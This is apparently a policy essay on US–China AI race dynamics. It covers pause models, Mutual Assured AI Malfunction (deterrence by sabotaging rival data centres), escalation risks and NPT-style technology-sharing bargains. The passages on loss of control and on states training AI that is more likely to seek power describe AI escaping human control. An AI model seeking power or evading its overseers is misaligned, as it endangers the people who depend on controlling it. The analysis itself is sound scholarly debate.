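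Inspection would show rivals how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that such information can make a race more or less dangerous. Rivals may neglect safety if they learn that they are close, but can take more precautions if they learn that they are far apart. In the example above, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions a quarter of the time. Their model also varies how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and the 2013 model has the most decisive kind, in which the slightest lead wins outright. Under an agreement, inspectors should probably try to show whether a state is keeping to a limit without showing how good its researchers are.

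### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a selfish state would stop racing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to maximise safety. A win carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both get −*C*. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher σ is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

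The main change from the 2013 model is that *C* can be greater than 1, so catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. In the earlier model, total enmity makes the two equally bad. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the same group at KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, argues that a missile mainly harms the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence also threatens its developer.

For equally capable states, let *s* be 0.85, the safety level of a state that races, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

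*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1,

and to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
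| Loser keeps 30 per cent, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A *C* of 1.6 means the step from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the step from victory to defeat. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would readily put *C* above 1.6, but an official who thinks defeat would be almost as bad may not.

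The result changes if one state is ahead. Under the first row's assumptions, a state with a lead of 0.3 pauses even if *C* is 0, because its rival is unlikely to catch up. But the rival races unless *C* is at least 3.9, because a sprint is its only real chance. A leader that pauses alone may therefore tempt the state behind it to hurry.

The word "pause" is misleading here because a state that pauses in this model can still win, and one of the two always does. The model therefore describes very careful development. When the winner takes all, a mutual pause leaves each of two equal states with an even chance of defeat. Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence and nobody is defeated, so they can treat defeat as no better than extinction and still find a trust dilemma. The formulas above would predict a race between equal states with the same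 view. A ban that held would be more attractive to a state that fears defeat than a slowdown that still ended with a winner.

Roussel and colleagues accept that their game has only one move and stops when the first state succeeds. They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up. Most of that evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. In its summary for general readers, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose. President Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

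Two studies from RAND, a US research organisation, suggest that the risk of catastrophe can favour cooperation. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. They tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the added risk. When it does not, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that one country will develop AGI, so a ban is not an option. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once its model includes existential risk that accumulates over time.

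### The case for trying to win

A government might reasonably give catastrophe and defeat different weights in its planning. Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient for the intensity of the rivalry. In the model, safety work slows capability, so a state that does more of it loses security whatever its rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both states cut safety to the minimum. The security formula leaves out catastrophe, so the model cannot show that racing is wise. But the reason given for leaving it out is plausible as a description of governments, which may see defeat as immediate and loss of control as a problem for later.

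Even a government that considers the risk of catastrophe may choose to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example that works against their own conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If being at China's mercy is as bad as extinction, the United States should build. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare this reasoning with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, reasoned differently about the fear that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. He later said that slavery under the Nazis would have been better than a chance of ending mankind.

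Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that racing hard would make the world safer. The United States could give up part of a comfortable lead to work on safety, he wrote, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last indefinitely, so a Chinese victory could be permanent. The formal models give his argument some support. In the 2013 model, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and the danger is greatest when the rivals are nearly level, so if the rival is going to race anyway, a wide lead is safer than a narrow one.

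Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would neither attack before the United States succeeded nor refuse its terms afterwards. An American monopoly could also produce a dictatorship in the United States. The leading government would have to want to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little interest in safety. Theft is another obstacle, because a rival that copies the finished model gets most of the benefit at little cost. But extreme secrecy to prevent theft would leave the rival no way to stop the project except force, which brings back the danger of war.

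### Would AI bring dominance at all?

These arguments are much weaker if superintelligence would not let one great power dominate another. Fearon addresses this question in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). As Rendall and colleagues report, he points out that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and he thinks nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy almost all its submarines and mobile launchers at once, or shoot down whatever they fire. A few missed warheads could destroy several of the attacker's cities. AI may also help the defender hide its submarines and launchers.

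If the gains are gradual, dominance is even less likely. The advantage might then go to whichever states spread AI through their economies most effectively, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies, and others could keep up without being first. Katzke and Futerman agree. Because their argument is conditional, a sceptic about dominance can accept every step and conclude only that nobody has a good military reason to race.

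Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rely on countermeasures. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people found viruses hard to imagine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is a good reason not to rule dominance out, but equally not to count on it when a government is deciding whether to risk a war.

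Some of the dangers arise even if states only believe that superintelligence would bring dominance. Beijing might attack an American project because it wrongly believed that the project would threaten its submarines. Loss of control is different, because a system that people cannot restrain might do terrible harm whether or not it would have changed the balance of power.

The 2025 volume also contains opposing views on speed. Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability, while Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. According to Perry World House (2025), the University of Pennsylvania research centre that commissioned the volume with RAND, part of the question is whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If the ambiguous period is riskier, slowing down would prolong the greater danger.

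It is also unclear whether both countries are racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to get there first, and neither country has imposed secrecy on the scale of the early nuclear programmes. Washington has allowed the American company Nvidia to sell some of its advanced H200 AI chips to China, which seems inconsistent with a race for dominance. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. If the American government mistakes the company's plan for state policy, it could provoke the race it fears.

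### What a government must believe

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how the conclusions depend on a few beliefs. Suppose a state values both defeat and catastrophe at 0, a world without superintelligence at 1, and its own dominance at *v*. Let *r* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *a* the chance that the rival builds it if the state holds back. If building it guarantees victory unless catastrophe occurs, then building is worth (1 − *r*)*v* and holding back is worth 1 − *a*.

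With *v* at 1, *r* at 10 per cent and *a* at 20 per cent, building is worth 0.9 and holding back 0.8. An agreement that cut *a* to 5 per cent would make holding back the better choice, at 0.95. But if the state thinks dominance is worth just a fifth more than mutual restraint, building is worth 1.08 and no agreement can make holding back worth as much. Only a higher perceived risk of catastrophe could then persuade the state to hold back. With *r* at 30 per cent, building is worth 0.84, and the state would hold back if it thought the chance of the rival building was below 16 per cent.

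| Course of action | What the government must believe |
|---|---|
| Hold back whatever the rival does | Catastrophe is far worse than defeat, and joining the race would make it much more likely |
| Hold back if the rival does too | Dominance is not worth the risk of building, and the rival is likely enough to comply |
| Race whatever the rival does | Dominance is worth the risk even when the rival holds back |
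| Win a long lead and spend it on safety | The rival can neither steal the lead nor destroy it, and whoever is in power will slow down when the time comes |
| Compete as with any other technology | Nuclear deterrence will survive, and a state that comes second can catch up |

The two governments may hold different beliefs. If Beijing would hold back in return for American restraint but Washington wants dominance for its own sake, there will be a race, and better verification will not prevent it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers an approach that a government could follow if it cannot decide what to believe. It advises the United States to strengthen the systems AI depends on and prepare to counter any military uses of AI its rivals develop, without making winning the goal or trying to slow progress.

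## Deterrence by threatened sabotage as a basis for restraint

A state that tries to withstand its rivals' progress, as Frelinger and Mueller advise, leaves those rivals free to continue. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose stopping them with threats of sabotage. They argue that a great power would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a danger to its survival, whether or not the rival kept control of the system, and would therefore disable the project before it could succeed. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the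 other could destroy it in return.

The paper predicts that states will sabotage threatening AI projects, and it recommends that they keep their own projects open to sabotage so that the threat stays real.

MAIM is the deterrence part of a three-part strategy, and it deals with rival great powers. The other two parts are non-proliferation, which keeps advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which keeps a country from falling behind. Non-proliferation and deterrence conflict over security, because a state wants its models safe from terrorists but, under MAIM, still within reach of a rival's intelligence service. Oscar Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that anyone who favours MAIM should not seek the highest of five security levels, which could withstand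 a determined operation by a major state.

### A bargain made through threats

The two governments could rely on tacit bargaining instead of a signed agreement, with each learning the other's limits from what the other said and attacked. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities. Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker how much force it needs.

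Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add several conditions for keeping this deterrence stable. Each side should know what would trigger each step of escalation. Data centres should be far from cities so that attacks on the centres would kill few people. States should not harden their projects against attack, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences and left both superpowers vulnerable. Inspections should gradually replace spying.

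The threat of sabotage is meant to lower the payoff a state expects from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state and racing alone is worth 5, so it races. Suppose its rival can stop the project with probability *m*, leaving the state with a payoff of *x*. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *m*) + *xm*, which is less than 4 only if *m* is above 1/(5 − *x*). If *x* is 3, the rival needs a better than even chance of stopping the project. If dominance is worth 14 instead of 5, the rival needs a chance of more than about 91 per cent. If *x* is 4, the threat never works, because a state whose project is stopped does as well as it would have under mutual restraint.

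*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes roughly that last objection, that a state loses its programme whether it halts it or a rival sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races regardless. The racer has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it has a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores the early warnings, its rivals learn what it intends and can justify stronger measures.

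This is a fair reply, but much of the added burden on the racer comes from those stronger measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains the problem by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it will suffer even if the attempt succeeds. Denial is usually less likely to escalate, but sabotage may only delay an AI project, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model and their hardware differs from site to site. In a small, informal sample of war games that the author has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. If sabotage can't stop a project, the threat has to rely on punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

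### Would China expect to lose everything?

Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises. For simplicity, he assumes the United States leads and China is the saboteur. The roles could be reversed, and Russia might have a stronger motive, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

The first premise is that if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China expects near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. The strongest reason to believe this is that AI may automate AI research, with each system helping to build a better one, so that a small lead grows very quickly. The United States might also lose control of its system, which would be no better for China. Chinese intelligence would probably see enough of this to be alarmed.

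However, Fearon also questioned whether even superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. A state can, for instance, cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

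In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, a six-month gap could become a large difference in power, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja put so much weight on automated research.

The forecast therefore holds only if AI progresses at a moderate speed. Nobody gains a decisive lead if progress is too slow, and China may notice too late if it is too fast. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to react, and gives the first premise a probability of about 70 per cent.

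### Would China recognise the moment and act?

The second premise is that if China expects disempowerment, it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. To do that, it must first decide which projects are forbidden.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Critics reply that a state could approach this line in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the process is arguably already in an early stage, because AI coding agents are central to AI engineering. MIRI adds that a system that improves at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and that developers often improve a model after its main training. Developers themselves have trouble predicting these gains, and a foreign government has to judge them from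 outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe, where Russia can't know exactly which intrusion by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but is probably more cautious as a result. The weakness in these comparisons is that a blackout or an aircraft over the border is easy to see and only the response is in doubt, whereas a recursion inside a data centre might look much like the previous month's work.

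*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make forbidden AI work easier to detect. MIRI calls this circular, because a state must be able to detect forbidden work before it can credibly threaten to punish it, but it would get inspections only after the threat had succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary espionage, which is good enough for now because most AI laboratories have poor security. The RAND critics doubt that espionage would ever produce evidence strong enough to justify starting a war.

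The two sides also disagree about timing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to disrupt it. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that the recursion would finish before anyone could respond. If so, a state that waited for it to begin before acting would be too late.

Even a government that was sure of its evidence might hesitate to attack. As Wildeford and Delaney note, the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and firing missiles at American data centres would be far more provocative. China could also try to keep up by copying instead. States already launch cyberattacks on each other, but physical attacks on civilian AI facilities are far outside current practice. Hendrycks and Khoja think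 this could change once governments understand the danger, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

It is also uncertain whether China could do enough damage. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced work depends on fragile supply chains and a few very large data centres, which give off too much heat to bury easily. They seem to disagree partly about what counts as a successful attack. Damaging a few sites may be enough to interrupt one project, but preventing a determined country from starting again elsewhere is a much larger task.

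The main reason to expect China to act is that no American promise would bind the United States once it was dominant (the commitment problem). One possible remedy Delaney mentions is to train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build systems without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. He gives the second premise about a 60 per cent chance of being true.

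### Would the United States back down?

The third premise is that the United States would yield rather than risk a world war. Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and the country could get most of what it wants without dominance. China might also limit its own AI projects in return. If it were frightened enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept such limits, and racing ahead while attacking others would invite retaliation.

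But Washington might think Beijing was bluffing, especially as China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. American leaders might also fear looking weak, or they might continue the work in underground facilities or spread it over many sites. Delaney gives this premise a probability of about 60 per cent too.

Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. They also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not give way. Sabotage leading to defiance, and perhaps to war, is therefore about two-thirds as likely as the forecast slowdown. The figures are one analyst's guesses. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, though he recognises that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

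### What could keep a strike from escalating

Supporters of MAIM have reasons to hope an attack would stay limited. An attack on a remote data centre might kill nobody, an early cyberattack leaves time to negotiate, and a government can drop a project without admitting it gave in, for instance by citing its own safety concerns.

Secrecy makes this kind of deterrence harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state regardless. They also say early attacks can signal that a state has crossed a line, but an attack probably cannot do this if the victim takes it for an accident or blames the wrong country. Hidden sabotage also adds to the private information that Fearon identified as a cause of war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already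 broken into its systems, so both could expect to win. The rival cannot correct the mistake without revealing its access.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is not very reassuring. According to Mazarr, MAIM reverses what made the Cold War stable. Neither superpower could gain by striking first because the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM requires states to be constantly ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

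Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which also aim to act before the weapon exists. Unlike Iran, however, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

More broadly, MAIM's proponents argue that critics blame it for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, which at least tries to impose some order on those attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are sympathetic to this argument but cannot say whether the danger of nuclear escalation is greater under MAIM or in an open race. If states would sabotage one another anyway, agreed steps and remote data centres should reduce the harm. But if they would not, teaching both governments that a rival's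 data centre is a legitimate target could create a new danger.

### Why the threat may wear out

Sabotage is a useful threat only while advanced AI depends on large, exposed data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this dependence will not last. Attacks on data centres do not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips, and training one model across several sites is becoming easier. Eventually a state could go beyond the current frontier without a giant data centre, so they think deterrence could slow AI development but not stop it permanently.

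Better defences could make the threat of sabotage dangerous before they make it ineffective. If AI systems fix most of the flaws in a project's software and guards keep saboteurs out, a rival has no option milder than missiles. It might then fire at the wrong data centre if it misjudges where the most advanced work is happening. Cyberattacks may already be a weak option, since few have had a major effect even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

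The threat also works only if each government believes that the other sees advanced AI as either a path to dominance or a serious danger, and would act on that view. A leader who has never taken either possibility seriously may unknowingly provoke sabotage.

Deterrence by threatened sabotage could raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. A slower race leaves more time for safety work, but states that rely on mutual sabotage would want AI that is good at outwitting and overpowering an adversary, and such systems may be more likely to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say which effect is larger, partly because states would train AI to serve their own interests in any case.

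### Negotiating limits or hiding the project

Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as temporary, and want it to hold for some years until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They think the threat of sabotage would itself bring about this move, because it would give governments the strong reason they need to open their data centres to inspectors. An agreed halt would also need a way to stop violators, which states practised in sabotage would already have.

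The same fear could lead a state to bury its data centres and conceal its progress. Wildeford and Delaney consider this a real alternative for the United States, which could also commit in advance to massive retaliation against any saboteur. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry for the sake of stability, so that nobody can gain from striking first. He would combine this with mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI projects. Under MAIM, however, the same construction might be grounds for an attack. This is another instance of the security dilemma, since a state that only wants protection from criminals or terrorists could look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

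Hardening is currently slow. AI companies are generally thought to have reached only the second or third of the five security levels, and they could not reach the fourth or fifth within a few months. Until they do, a leading state has some reason to negotiate, because it cannot protect its projects from sabotage. But it also has a reason to prolong the talks while it builds better defences, so a promise to remain vulnerable has its own commitment problem. Its rival may therefore sabotage the projects early, before the opportunity passes, as a declining state may start a preventive war.

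Inspections would also create an unusually serious security risk of the kind that Coe and Vaynman describe, because under MAIM a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. A state might accept that risk if it trusted its rival to attack only forbidden projects. But it would be hard to tell such an attack from one meant to win the race, and in the war games that MIRI describes, the two sides sabotaged each other while both continued to race.

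MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Rivals could see a breach well before it became dangerous, but they would also give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least wait longer for them. Delaney, too, thinks a stable arrangement depends on verification, because a state unsure of its rival's compliance is under pressure to break out first. He recommends verification research both to those who favour MAIM and to those who would prefer the United States to race.

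A limit on chips or data centres is close to a rule that two governments could write into a treaty and then uphold by force. In *Time* magazine in 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that states first agree to stop frontier AI development and then be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even in a country outside the agreement. The target would know the rule in advance, but a country that had never accepted it might still treat the strike as an act of war.

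## What a leading state can offer: shared technology and promises not to dominate

A state that leads in AI can offer its rivals something in return for holding back, instead of threatening their data centres. The best-known bargain of this kind is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and countries with nuclear technology agreed to share its civilian uses.

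### Civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire one and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Every member may take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy, and promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

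The promise of civilian technology was added to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to win over the many governments that objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers had not planned to offer it, and by the end of 1966 they had agreed only that the treaty should stop the transfer of weapons technology, according to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft that takes the NPT as a model for AI. Some of the objecting governments had bargaining power because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade.

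Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 could build them. It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the offer of civilian nuclear technology, since many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that states which receive civilian help are more likely to pursue weapons, because much of the same knowledge is used for both. But one of those studies also finds that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a trade at all, partly because the United States also shared technology with some countries outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that states without nuclear weapons would not have accepted the treaty without the offer. This seems right, but it does more to explain why those states signed the treaty than why they kept to it.

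The nuclear powers made the weaker commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons and sets no timetable for disarmament. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty became the third in a row to end without an agreed text, this time because of a deadlock over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, Geo News reported in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

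A member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that the right to civilian benefits depends on meeting the treaty's other obligations. Suppliers can enforce this condition by withholding fuel and equipment, but they cannot take back what a country's engineers have already learned.

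### How shared technology could end a race

Stafford and Trager ask whether a similar trade could stop a race towards transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. In their model, a leader and a laggard decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. A state that has a discovery to itself gets its full value, and two states that share it get half each. Any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough. In every period after the breakthrough, the state that reached it first benefits and the other suffers a loss.

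Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and they race. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying to develop it. The leader loses half the value of what it shares but is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

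Whether the two accept depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average. The winner gains 1 per period, and the table shows the results when the other side loses 4 or 1.

| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Losing costs 4 per period | Losing costs 1 per period |
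|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laggard refuses the deal | The leader refuses |
| 2 | Both accept | The leader refuses |
| 3 or more | The leader refuses | The leader refuses |

A deal is possible only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three ahead is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. The deal also disappears when less is at stake. The laggard would then accept however far behind it was, but the leader would not fear the race enough to share its discoveries.

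The value of ordinary AI discoveries also matters. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing on its own. If it is high compared with the harm from accidents, both states will race whatever the gap. The enormous commercial demand for AI suggests that the real race could be of the second kind, but it is hard to be sure because nobody knows how to measure AI knowledge in units. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule.

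Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail because neither side can commit to the deal. A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can fail too, because each discovery the leader makes widens the gap, until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing just before that point. The leader can foresee that as well and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race. Payments can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries come so slowly that the laggard can expect to be paid for a long time.

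The leader could instead let the laggard use its AI remotely without revealing how it works. Stafford and Trager mention this option but do not analyse it. It seems to have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would fall further behind in know-how and the leader could cut off access once the threat of a race had passed.

### Deals without verification

Stafford and Trager consider the case where the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard keeps receiving technology while it cheats, so it never falls further behind than when the deal began. But it has to fund the research, it cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. For some values in the model, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. For others, the laggard would not gain, especially when the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents are likely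 or damaging.

In the opposite case, the laggard may not know what the leader has discovered. The leader can then promise to share one older discovery every few periods, whatever its own progress. This can also work, although an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has none left or is breaking its promise. In each of these versions, only one side lacks information about the other, so the results do not show that a deal would survive if neither could check on the other. Stafford and Trager expect real agreements to need some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

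The model may also overstate how stable the deal is. In the model, every discovery has the same chance of being the breakthrough, so the temptation to cheat does not grow with time. But a government that saw signs that a breakthrough was near might decide a short, secret sprint was worth the risk.

A larger difficulty is that a leader who succeeds keeps the last discovery, while the laggard has given up its chance of winning in return for earlier technology. The model leaves out war and sabotage, so the laggard cannot respond by attacking. The NPT offers little guidance, because most of the countries that gave up the bomb were not great-power rivals of the states that kept it. China would want to know what the United States intended to do with a breakthrough before agreeing to let the United States have one.

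### Joint projects and who controls them

A joint project would give both countries a share in the breakthrough itself. The Baruch Plan is the main precedent for international ownership, and *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of that period, finds that radical schemes of this sort can win broad support. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Stafford and Trager suggest an institution more like the IAEA that would share knowledge with states that gave up certain kinds of research.

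Joint ownership does not settle who is in control. The country hosting the computers could seize them. Copying is an even greater danger, because a thief could steal the numbers that make up a trained model, known as its weights, and run it elsewhere. Scientists from each country would also take home what they had learned, so a member that left could race from a better position than before it joined. The partners could spread the hardware across several countries and require joint approval to use the model, but they would still have to agree in advance on what it should do. If each great power had a veto, a deadlock could leave the project idle. Under majority voting, a great power could lose a vote on its own security, which it would hardly accept.

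Benefits are easier to share than control, but a state that depends on another's goodwill for them can lose them. Davidson, in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to the best AI. He admits that ensuring continued access is the hard part, and asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States refused. The laggard in Stafford and Trager's model can start racing again, but Britain needs some other credible alternative.

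### Promises about how to use an advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. They do not claim that such dominance is possible. But a rival that feared American dominance might start a preventive war, so reassurance would serve American interests too. Private companies build most American AI, but a rival may not see them as separate from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American power.

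There are two main reasons to doubt a promise of restraint. One is the commitment problem. Penalties that matter to the United States today might seem trivial once it is much stronger. The other is that the people in charge could change, or could want different things once they had the power to get them.

Spending money to prove good intentions does not help much. Suppose each side would lose 3 in a war, an aggressive United States values dominance at 10, and a restrained one places no value on it. China will refrain from attacking only if Washington spends 2 on a gesture of goodwill. A restrained government would spend the 2, since losing 2 is better than losing 3. An aggressive government would too, because it could dominate China later and finish with 8. China therefore can't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces. A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks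 a promise not to dominate is more useful, but it would have to be at least 10 to restrain the aggressive government.

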